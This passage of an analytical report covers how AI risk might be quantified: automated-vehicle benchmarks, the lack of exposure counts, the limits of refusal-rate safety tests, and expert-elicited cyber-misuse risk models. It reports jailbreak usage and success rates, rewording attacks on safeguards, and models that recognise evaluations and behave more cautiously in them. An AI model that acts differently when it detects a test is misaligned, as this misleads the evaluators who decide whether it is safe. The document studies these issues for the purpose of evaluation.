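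Crash rates also leave out some harms. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department, many of which obstructed emergency crews. Eleven occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. A robotaxi that stops because it can't interpret a scene may avoid a crash but delay an ambulance. They add that robotaxis could attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Total deaths might then rise even if every robotaxi were as safe as a human driver.

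Positive risk balance also does not determine how much safer than a human the vehicle should be. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, which the company judges separately before each release. Automated vehicles therefore have most of what a risk benchmark requires, but no agreed limit.

### A fixed use

To estimate how much harm a fault will do, an engineer has to know what people will use the system for. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from this requirement. For a tool that screens X-rays for cancer, developers must record which machines supply the images and how far a clinician independently checks the result, because a missed tumour matters less if a second reader is likely to find it.

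Nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose model. The same model may help one person plan a party and another calculate a dose, and an arithmetic mistake that would spoil the party could kill the patient. A driverless taxi can be restricted to permitted streets, but a language model often can't distinguish a novelist's question about a poison from a question asked by someone who intends to use it.

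One answer is to set a risk limit for each use. The dosing assistant in the earlier example could run on a general-purpose model and still have a defined purpose, users and unit of exposure. This approach seems most promising when a company builds a product for a particular job, because the company can investigate how that job can go wrong.

It doesn't cover uses that nobody has declared, and it doesn't limit the total risk across products. Suppose 1,000 products depend on one model and each is allowed to cause one death in ten years. Together they could cause 100 deaths a year without any of them breaching its limit, and one shared fault could affect them all at once. No one has an estimate of the number of dangerous uses of a general-purpose model comparable to aviation's hundred failure conditions.

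### Countable exposure

Santoro (2026), who advises a project that monitors AI incidents, argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the lack of a denominator is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting more of the failures. A count of harms can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different policies.

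Hiring tools have a fixed use, but their exposure is mostly unknown. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants, but this doesn't measure how many decisions the software influenced. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), even the unit of exposure is unclear. One could count the files, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do harm, but there is no register of any of these.

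Hospitals keep better records, but they also have to choose which unit to count. Santoro distinguishes the outputs of an AI system, the clinical decisions it informs and the patient encounters in which it is active. The choice can reverse a comparison between two hospitals, as these invented figures show.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 12 | 12 |
| AI outputs | 1,200,000 | 300,000 |
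| Decisions informed by AI | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 10 | 40 |
| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 5 | 3 |

Hospital A looks four times as safe per output, but Hospital B looks safer per decision. Hospital A's advantage may exist only because its system produces many alerts that nobody reads. Even the per-decision rate wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm, since some of the patients might have fared as badly without it. To estimate the AI's effect, the hospitals would need to compare similar patients treated with and without the system.

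Santoro treats automated vehicles as the exception because regulators can observe both crashes and miles. This slightly overstates what regulators can observe. Teoh and colleagues found no national requirement to report miles, and could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI, mostly count incidents without measuring how much the systems are used. They can show that a kind of harm happens and alert developers to failures they hadn't considered, but a rising count is much harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents of injury or property damage involving automated vehicles on US roads fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Miles driven rose about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents nearly doubled, and anyone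 who saw only that number would conclude that the vehicles were getting worse. The mileage figure is itself an estimate, extrapolated partly from Waymo's announcements and guesses at its share of total miles.

An incident rate can also mislead when its denominator doesn't match its numerator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides vehicle cases from the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles driven in California and obtains 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the human-driver rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the cases include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while the miles come only from California. The paper rightly warns against relying on the comparison.

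Part of the denominator problem is a lack of disclosure, since a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can log every request. But most requests offer no opportunity for serious harm, so counting them all doesn't show how often the chatbot could cause it. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion requests a month, including 1,000 from people planning violence, and helps with ten of those 1,000 requests. It fails once per 100 million requests, or once per 100 dangerous ones. If the number of harmless requests doubled, the first rate would fall by about half, but the chatbot would still help with ten dangerous requests a month.

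Epidemiologists often count cases per 100,000 people without knowing how many times each person met the hazard, and the nuclear safety goals also limit risk per person. A government could similarly limit the number of people per 100,000 whom deepfakes defraud each year, but it would need a much fuller count of victims than press reports provide. The limit would also apply to all deepfake tools together, so a developer still couldn't tell whether its own product was acceptable.

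### A reference system

For a narrow task, the reference level can be how well people now do it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers of a cancer-screening tool set acceptable rates of correct and false alarms by considering what human experts achieve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts reading 10,000 scans find 64 of 80 cancers and raise 400 false alarms. A regulator could require the tool to find at least 64 of the cancers in those scans and raise no more than 400 false alarms.

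A general-purpose model replaces different things for different people. Someone who asks it about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or ignored it. Using the model could be more dangerous than calling a doctor but safer than ignoring the pain. A comparison with human performance also misses the risk that one model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a thousand doctors would make many different mistakes.

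However, the reference need not be a similar system. Like the US nuclear regulator, a legislature could start from people's ordinary risk of accidental death. If it adopted the nuclear limit of 5 in 10 million a year, it would permit 150 deaths a year in a country of 300 million people. That limit may be too high or too low, but a legislature could set it without an earlier chatbot for comparison. For deaths, then, the lack of a reference system is a weaker obstacle than the lack of a fixed use or countable exposure. Estimating how many deaths the model caused would be harder than setting the limit. Instead of ordinary accident risk, developers often use existing tools or rival models as their baseline, an approach known as marginal risk.

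A new limit based on any reference level can preserve a risk that was already too high. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices, responded to the institute's study in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. Its chief executive said that people had expected automated vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human driving record. The fact that people accept that record does not necessarily make its level of risk acceptable.

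### Changing models, adaptable people and harms without a common unit

Even when all three conditions are met, the evidence may come from a version of the system that has since been replaced. Koopman and Wagner list software changes during a test campaign as a threat to its validity, and doubt that any company could afford to repeat full-scale road testing before every update. Waymo's comparison combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few miles for each.

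Figures that combine software releases can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has had 100 injury crashes in 200 million miles, and a new release doubles the crash rate. Over the next five million miles, the fleet has about five crashes instead of two or three, and its overall rate rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 per million miles. Waymo addresses this by assessing each release separately before it goes on the road, so it decides based on predictions and checks them later against the crash record. An update to a general-purpose model may alter thousands of uses at once, most of which the developer may not know about.

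People who want to cause harm present a different difficulty because they adapt to safeguards, whereas a worn valve fails at much the same rate whether or not engineers have studied it. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests in a test, and each new wording has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who tries 200 wordings then has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If that person publishes the wording that worked, others may need only one attempt. The failure rate was correct for the requests in the test, but it doesn't predict how often determined people will succeed.

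Risk can sometimes be measured even when attackers adapt. Banks can track card fraud even though thieves change their methods, because they see many small losses and can revise their estimates quickly. Rare attacks that could kill thousands of people don't provide that kind of data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its numerical goals for much the same reason.

Other harms are common enough to count but hard to compare. Imagine that human recruiters wrongly reject 20% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. A new hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of the men and 16% of the women. Both groups do better, so the tool passes a test modelled on positive risk balance. But qualified women are now twice as likely as qualified men to be wrongly rejected, and it isn't obvious how large a drop in total errors would justify that inequality. Santoro wants health-care rates broken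 down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide such differences.

Weighing discrimination against injury is harder still. Nolte and colleagues widen the definition of harm to include any violation of people's values, such as physical well-being or mobility. That definition can include unfair treatment, but somebody still has to decide how much each value counts. Courts put a price on discrimination when they award compensation, and regulators put a price on preventing a death. Dividing one price by the other would give an exchange rate, but few people would accept that a certain number of unfair rejections equals a life.

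Setting a separate limit for each harm avoids having to weigh one harm against another, until a safeguard reduces one and increases another. Developers of automated vehicles already face this problem. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may hit fewer people, but Nolte and colleagues note that excessive caution reduces mobility, and the San Francisco incidents suggest that a stopped car can also block a fire engine.

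### Whether novelty is the obstacle

People often blame the lack of a benchmark on the newness of AI. The table suggests that the kind of system matters more.

| System | Fixed use | Countable exposure | Reference system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes, on permitted roads | Miles, if the company publishes them | Human drivers on the same roads |
| Cancer-screening tool | Yes | Scans | Clinicians reading similar scans |
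| Hiring tool | Yes | Decisions, though employers need not report them | Human recruiters, if somebody measures their errors |
| General-purpose chatbot | No | Requests, but not occasions of possible harm | Different for each use |

A new cancer-screening tool could have a limit on acceptable risk from its first day of use, because each scan is one occasion for error and clinicians' results provide a reference, while a chatbot may have no such limit even after years of use. Users' experience shows that the chatbot fails in many ways, but however long they use it, nobody can calculate a failure rate unless someone records the occasions for error and their outcomes.

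It is harder to show that a new system meets a limit. Koopman and Wagner cite an estimate that showing an automated vehicle is safe by road testing alone would probably take billions of miles, far more than a company can drive before launch. They propose that developers release a vehicle once testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, then use near misses and other early warnings to correct faults before deaths accumulate. This approach requires trust in the developer when the evidence is weakest. It also requires a safety target set before release, because without one the developer would have no fixed point at which to conclude that the vehicle had failed.

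## What a safety test score says about risk

A new language model has no accident record, so developers rely heavily on safety tests when they decide whether to release it. Many of these tests give the model a fixed set of harmful requests and measure the share it refuses. A refusal rate of 98% doesn't show how often people will make such requests or how much harm the answers to the other 2% will do.

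### A review of 210 safety tests

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests to see what they measure. The researchers searched conference papers and preprints for words such as "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming" (testing by simulated attack), and kept the papers that introduced a safety test. They found no new patterns after coding 160 tests, and coded another 50 to make sure. One researcher coded each test and another checked the coding.

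They sorted the tests by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they have evidence of how it arises. Of these tests, 170 covered risks that met both conditions, such as insults. Another 33 looked for new forms of an expected risk, for example by automatically rewording prompts until a safeguard failed. Five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues, such as errors on unfamiliar data. Only two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

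| What the review found | Tests | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only predefined, known risks | 170 | 81% |
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Score mainly by pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Use single questions, with no longer conversation | 143 | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Distinguish levels and justify the scale | 14 | 7% |

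Yu and colleagues describe their counts as trends rather than precise measurements, which seems right because a keyword search doesn't produce a random sample and the sorting involves judgement. Testing for known risks is reasonable, just as it is reasonable for car makers to test brakes. But people may wrongly treat a high score as evidence about risks that the test left out, and only a third of the tests list those risks.

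The findings on severity matter more for estimating risk, because a pass-or-fail score counts a crude insult and a workable recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 14 tests both grade severity and justify their scale, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. Even on those scales, a harm at level 4 may not be twice as bad as one at level 2.

### Correcting a score for real use

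The failure rate in a test is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. Most real requests are harmless, so Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying this rate by the share of real requests that are of the harmful kind:

*Share of all requests that get a harmful answer = failure rate in the test × share of real requests that are of this kind*

Their example takes its failure rates from *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 5,694 prompts covering 314 kinds of risk named in government regulations and company policies. The real requests come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a set of a million conversations collected over about a year from consenting users of a free chatbot. An automatic moderation tool estimated how many messages concerned violence, sexual content and other sensitive subjects.

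The published table's results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula, apparently because the two refusal rates were swapped. With the rates as printed in that table, the formula would give 0.15% for violence and 0.90% for sexual content. The table below uses the rates from the paper's appendix. These rates are for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, so they illustrate the method and don't describe current systems.

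| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Failure rate | Share of real messages | Harmful answers as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1.15% |

In the test, the model fails 1.3 times as often on sexual content as on violence. The difference is almost tenfold after correcting for how often users asked for each, because they asked for sexual content much more often. A developer who looked only at the test scores would think the two problems were about equally common.

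The corrected figures depend heavily on which conversations the shares come from. The free chatbot didn't require an account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted people seeking toxic content. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to publish, the same moderation tool classed only 0.08% of messages as sexual. With that share, the result for sexual content falls more than seventyfold, from 1.15% to about 0.016%.

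Measured toxicity also depends on the classifier. On the free chatbot, one classifier flagged 6.05% of users' messages as toxic and another flagged 8.12%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Toxicity scores also differ between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with five chatbots, the average score ranged from 0.0088 for Perplexity to 0.0407 for Claude. This may reflect who uses each chatbot and which conversations they share, as well as how the chatbot answers. Each developer therefore needs figures from its own product.

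Yu and colleagues also did a similar calculation for recent models, using a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. Because many more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude, the researchers estimate about 46,200 interactions of this kind a month with the OpenAI model and 2,300 with the Anthropic one, a twentyfold difference despite identical scores. They based these estimates on surveys and an assumed frequency of use because they had no counts of real conversations.

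The correction makes the doubtful assumption that a model fails on real requests as often as on the test prompts. The test's designers wrote prompts with an obviously harmful purpose, whereas the real requests that a moderation tool flags may include a scene from a novel. The test also counts only clear refusals as successes, so a vague and useless answer is scored as "harmful". Finally, the result is a rate of bad answers, and estimating injuries or losses from it requires modeling what people do with those answers.

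### How much a clean result can prove

A model that passes every prompt in a test can still have a true failure rate above zero, because the test may have missed the failures by chance. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

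For example, 300 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. Stricter limits need proportionally more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 5 weeks |
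| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 95 years |

If one of *n* trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Small tests therefore prove little about rare failures. In the results that Yu and colleagues use, Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model from 2024, refused every request about self-harm. The test seems to have included about 90 such prompts, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3.3%.

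A system can also meet a limit and still fail a test meant to show that it does. The invented dosing assistant described earlier causes two hospital admissions per million questions. To show that it causes no more than five per million, its developer would need 600,000 questions without an admission. But the assistant would cause an average of 1.2 admissions over that many questions, so it has only about a 30% chance of causing none. The developer would also have to find out what happened to each patient.

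By the same arithmetic, testing alone cannot prove that software is extremely reliable. Showing that a flight-control program meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than 340 years.

Aviation regulators rely instead on strict methods of design and review, which are harder to apply to machine learning. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that data largely determine how a trained component behaves, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions. An engineer can check those instructions line by line, but reading a model's training data would not show what the model will do.

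Test-driving has the same limit. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers have about one fatal crash every 45 million miles. A developer would need to test its driverless car for 135 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about six years to cover that distance.

Measuring the fatal crash rate takes far longer than ruling out a high one. A 20% margin of error requires about 96 fatal crashes, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of crashes. At the human rate, that would take 4.3 billion miles, which agrees with the estimate of billions of miles that Koopman and Wagner cite. This is why developers look at injuries and minor crashes, which build up much sooner.

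### Why real tests prove less than the formula

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble a random sample of real use. Safety tests for language models rarely meet either condition.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that a system's failure rate in a test matches its failure rate in operation only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as real use. A simple test counts every input equally, while the failure rate in operation depends on how often each input occurs. For a complex system like a self-driving car, nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs in real use.

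Suppose the dosing assistant gives dangerous answers to 1 in 100,000 questions about adults and 1 in 1,000 questions about children (again, invented figures). Its overall failure rate depends on the mix of questions:

| Share of questions about children | Dangerous answers per 100,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 50%, in the test | About 50 |
| 2%, at release | About 3 |
| 20%, after parents start to use it | About 21 |

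The test overstates the risk at release by a factor of seventeen. The risk then rises sevenfold without a change to the assistant. If the test had contained only questions about adults, it would have understated the risk.

Test designers often have good reasons not to imitate real use. Zeng and colleagues had language models draft prompts, which people then revised. They reworded the prompts in unusual dialects or added an appeal to authority, because such changes make a model less likely to refuse. This helps them find weaknesses, but it also means that a 15% failure rate in their test can't be used as an estimate of how often the model fails for ordinary users.

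Rewording also makes the trials less independent. Each kind of risk has about 18 prompts, or roughly six ideas in three versions each. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. If the 90 self-harm prompts count as only 30 independent trials, Claude 3 Sonnet's perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% instead of 3.3%.

#### People who choose their own prompts

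Many people who want harmful answers copy "jailbreaks", texts written to get round a model's safeguards, from the internet rather than working out their own wording. Zhao and colleagues found seven well-known jailbreaks 9,845 times in the conversations they studied, and about half of these attempts produced a toxic answer. The success rate ranged from 16% for the least effective jailbreak to 71% for the most effective. Only 211 users made 3,903 of the attempts with a jailbreak called Narotica, which succeeded 62% of the time.

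Developers can add a new jailbreak to the test and fix the weakness it exploits, but the next score will still measure only resistance to attacks they already know.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Some recent models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looked like an evaluation. If training rewarded caution on prompts written in a certain style, the model may be more cautious with test prompts in that style than with ordinary messages, even without any plan to deceive.

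A hypothetical model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise. If it recognises four in five of the test prompts, it will score 97.2%, which suggests a failure rate of 2.8%, but the rate in real use is 10%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The developer would have to use prompts that more closely resemble real messages, or examine the model's behaviour in real use.

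#### Tests that stop separating models

A test saturates when leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On a test with 90 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 91% chance of a perfect score, but one that fails five times as often still has a 64% chance, so both may reach the top of the ranking. Yu and colleagues cite a failure rate of only 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, on the copyright requests in one widely used test.

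A model may also score high because it was trained on the test questions. Nearly nine in ten of the tests in the review use fixed data, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. Its score can then rise without any change in how it responds to new requests. Designers can write new questions, and the 2026 test on distressed teenagers did find weaknesses in recent models. But replacing the questions makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

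### Which decisions test scores support

Tests can still find faults and compare models, even if they can't measure risk directly. Zeng and colleagues gave 22 models the same prompts and found average refusal rates from 15% to 89%, a gap too wide to be explained by chance. When given a person's financial details, most models would also decide whether that person should get a loan, and wouldn't warn against using the answer in real life. A developer can act on that finding without knowing how many people ask for loan decisions.

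The smaller the difference between two systems' scores, the more questions a test needs to detect it. In the earlier comparison of two dosing assistants, one answered 97% of the questions safely and the other 95%. If each answered 100 questions, that is three failures against five, which could easily be due to chance, but if each answered 10,000, it is 300 against 500, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

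Yu and colleagues note that their correction for real use preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one kind of request, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same share of real use. The ranking can change when the results are added across several kinds, as it does for two hypothetical models when the shares come from the free chatbot.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
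| Failure rate on violence | 2% | 14% |
| Failure rate on sexual content | 10% | 4% |
| Simple average | 6% | 9% |
| Harmful answers as a share of all messages | 0.61% | 0.35% |

Model A has the better average score, but Model B would give fewer harmful answers. Model B might still be more dangerous, because it helps with violence seven times as often as Model A. Choosing between them requires judging how severe each kind of harm is, which most tests leave out.

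Tests are better at showing that a system is too dangerous than at showing that it is safe enough. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 prompts, and a model fails ten times on 1,000 prompts drawn from real use. If the model met the limit, the chance of so many failures would be less than one in a million, so the developer has strong grounds to hold it back. If the model had no failures on the same test, the developer could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, a bound three times the limit.

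| Decision | Evidence that a test can provide |
|---|---|
| Repair a fault | A failure that testers can reproduce |
| Withdraw an update | A clearly worse score than the previous version on the same prompts |
| Choose between two models for one job | A difference too large for chance, on prompts typical of that job |
| Reject a system that exceeds a limit | More failures than the limit allows, on prompts that resemble real use |
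| Accept the remaining risk | Part of the evidence, alongside exposure, severity and a limit |

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes accepting the remaining risk as a combination of technical and moral judgement. It argues that the developer should not make the moral judgement alone.

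## Models that turn test scores into estimates of harm

Researchers are adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the method nuclear engineers use for reactor accidents, to turn test scores into estimates of harm. When people misuse AI, the chain of events also depends on what attackers, victims and defenders decide to do.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step version developed mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They hope it will eventually support claims such as 90% confidence that an AI system with a certain test score would lead to more than $1 billion of damage a year. They make no claim that it works for bias or job losses. For misuse, the calculation has four factors:

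*Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The tests used in this calculation measure ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, so a high score means more danger, whereas on the refusal tests described earlier it is a good sign.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. Existing lists give 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. The analysts drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help.

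They then split each scenario into the events that must happen for the attack to succeed. This makes each event easier to estimate and shows where a safeguard would help most, but it can make the overall estimate less accurate. An expert may know roughly how often state hackers get into a network without knowing how often each of their methods works, and any list of methods will leave some out. Murray and colleagues advise against a split that would add more error than it removes.

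The same trade-off arises when a panel of experts gives only an overall probability of catastrophe. The experts can allow for routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. But two experts who give the same figure may have different catastrophes in mind, and a reader who disagrees with them can't tell which step to dispute.

The third step is to estimate the harm that attackers would do without useful AI. Analysts draw this baseline from incident records and case studies, and an expert reviews it. To test the review, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one person could spot errors of that size.

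The fourth and fifth steps bring in the test scores. For each factor, analysts pick the test that seems most relevant, rank its tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask experts to suppose it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a crime group with full access to that system is to develop the malware it needs. The answers link each level of ability to a value of the factor, so analysts can later convert a new system's score into an estimate of harm without consulting experts again.

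Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for every factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

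The invented figures below describe a fraud in which criminals break into a firm's e-mail and change the bank details on an invoice. The right-hand column assumes an AI system that can solve a particular test task.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the firm's e-mail | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then finding a suitable invoice | 50% | 60% |
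| Chance that the payment then goes through | 30% | 30% |
| Loss per successful fraud | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $6 million | $19.4 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but together the increases more than triple the loss.

Suppose the experts are unsure about three of the figures in the right-hand column and give a 90% confidence range for each: 40 to 90 groups, 30 to 120 attempts per group, and a 20% to 45% chance of getting into the e-mail. The loss would be $4 million with all three at the bottom of their ranges and $87 million with all three at the top. If the uncertainties are independent, the three figures are unlikely to reach the same extreme together, so about 90% of the simulated losses would lie between $8 million and $48 million (assuming log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail).

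### Nine risk models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios and measures the harm in dollars. The attackers in these scenarios range from amateurs to the best state hackers. The table shows how the estimated yearly loss changes when attackers use the best AI of autumn 2025.

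| Attackers | Attack | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Invoice fraud through deceptive e-mails | Up, by the most |
| Very small crime groups | Data theft with bought passwords | Up |
| Very small crime groups | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| Crime syndicates | Overloading a bank's or retailer's online services | Up |
| Crime syndicates | Ransomware against small firms | Up |
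| Crime syndicates | Ransomware against large firms | Down |
| Highly capable state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up |
| Highly capable state-level hackers | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Up |
| A leading state's top hacking unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Down |

The researchers used two tests to represent AI ability. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In the best results available for the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on most of Cybench and an OpenAI coding tool scored 12.5% on BountyBench. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the study's estimates no longer describe the best ones. The researchers also estimated losses for a hypothetical system that could solve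 the hardest tasks they had selected, and these losses were higher still.

The baseline for ransomware against small firms shows how such an estimate is calculated. Ransomware gangs steal or lock a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers assumed 10 gangs of about ten people, with each gang making 200 attempts a year and each attempt having a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average ransom cost across all victims is $165,000. The total cost to victims is about $100 million a year.

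The researchers compared this estimate with ransom payments reported by Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as members of these ten gangs, all gangs together would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated loss, so the comparison does not test the other four-fifths.

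### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a Delphi panel, and nine accepted. The panel covered only ransomware attacks on small firms. Even this one scenario had ten factors with five test tasks each, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, before the second round.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

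The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder. Some expected AI to help new gangs start up with old ransomware code that anyone can obtain. Others thought reputation and contacts were the real barrier, and noted that LockBit, a well-known ransomware group, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Better tests of hacking skill would not settle this dispute, because it is about how criminals do business.

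In the scenario that both groups considered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated experts may be underestimating the risk, in which case eight of the nine results are too low. Even if the two groups had agreed closely, they could have made the same mistake.

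The simulated experts were also inconsistent. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them it could solve the easier ones too.

The two decreases in the table also call for caution. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average even when the most likely value stays the same, so part of the decrease may come from how they expressed uncertainty.

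The next table shows some of the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the range that contained 90% of the simulated values.

| Factor | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 61% (10% to 92%) | 60% (23% to 90%) |
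| Number of gangs | 12 (3.7 to 58) | 18 (5.1 to 64) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70 million ($0.28 million to $1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38 million to $1.53 million) |

The differences between the columns' most likely values are small compared with the width of the ranges. The direction of a change may still be clearer than its size, because an expert who gives high figures for one level of AI may also do so for the other. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but think the comparisons can help defenders set priorities.

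### Updating the estimates with a Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a Bayesian network to assess when AI makes the risk of cyberattacks intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. One node might be the quality of AI-written malware and another the skill of the attackers. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, and evidence about one node changes the probabilities of others. A final node could show how likely the overall risk is to be low, medium, high or intolerable.

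Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, made up mainly of necessary steps that either succeed or fail. Jackson and colleagues warn that such a simplified structure can miss partial successes and interactions between steps. They propose combining expert opinion with incident data, test results and simulated attacks, and revising the network as new evidence arrives.

Analysts can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a number of past observations. In an invented example, experts expect AI-written e-mails to fool 20% of recipients. The analysts give this opinion the weight of ten observations, so it counts as two people fooled out of ten. In a later trial, the e-mails fool 20 of 40 people. The combined estimate is 22 out of 50, or 44%. If the analysts had given the opinion the weight of 100 observations, the estimate would have been 40 out of 140, or about 29%.

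The choice of weight can therefore change the result considerably. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing it on how confident the experts are, but the ransomware panel's results cast some doubt on this. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well should give wider ranges the further their estimates are from the group's average. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

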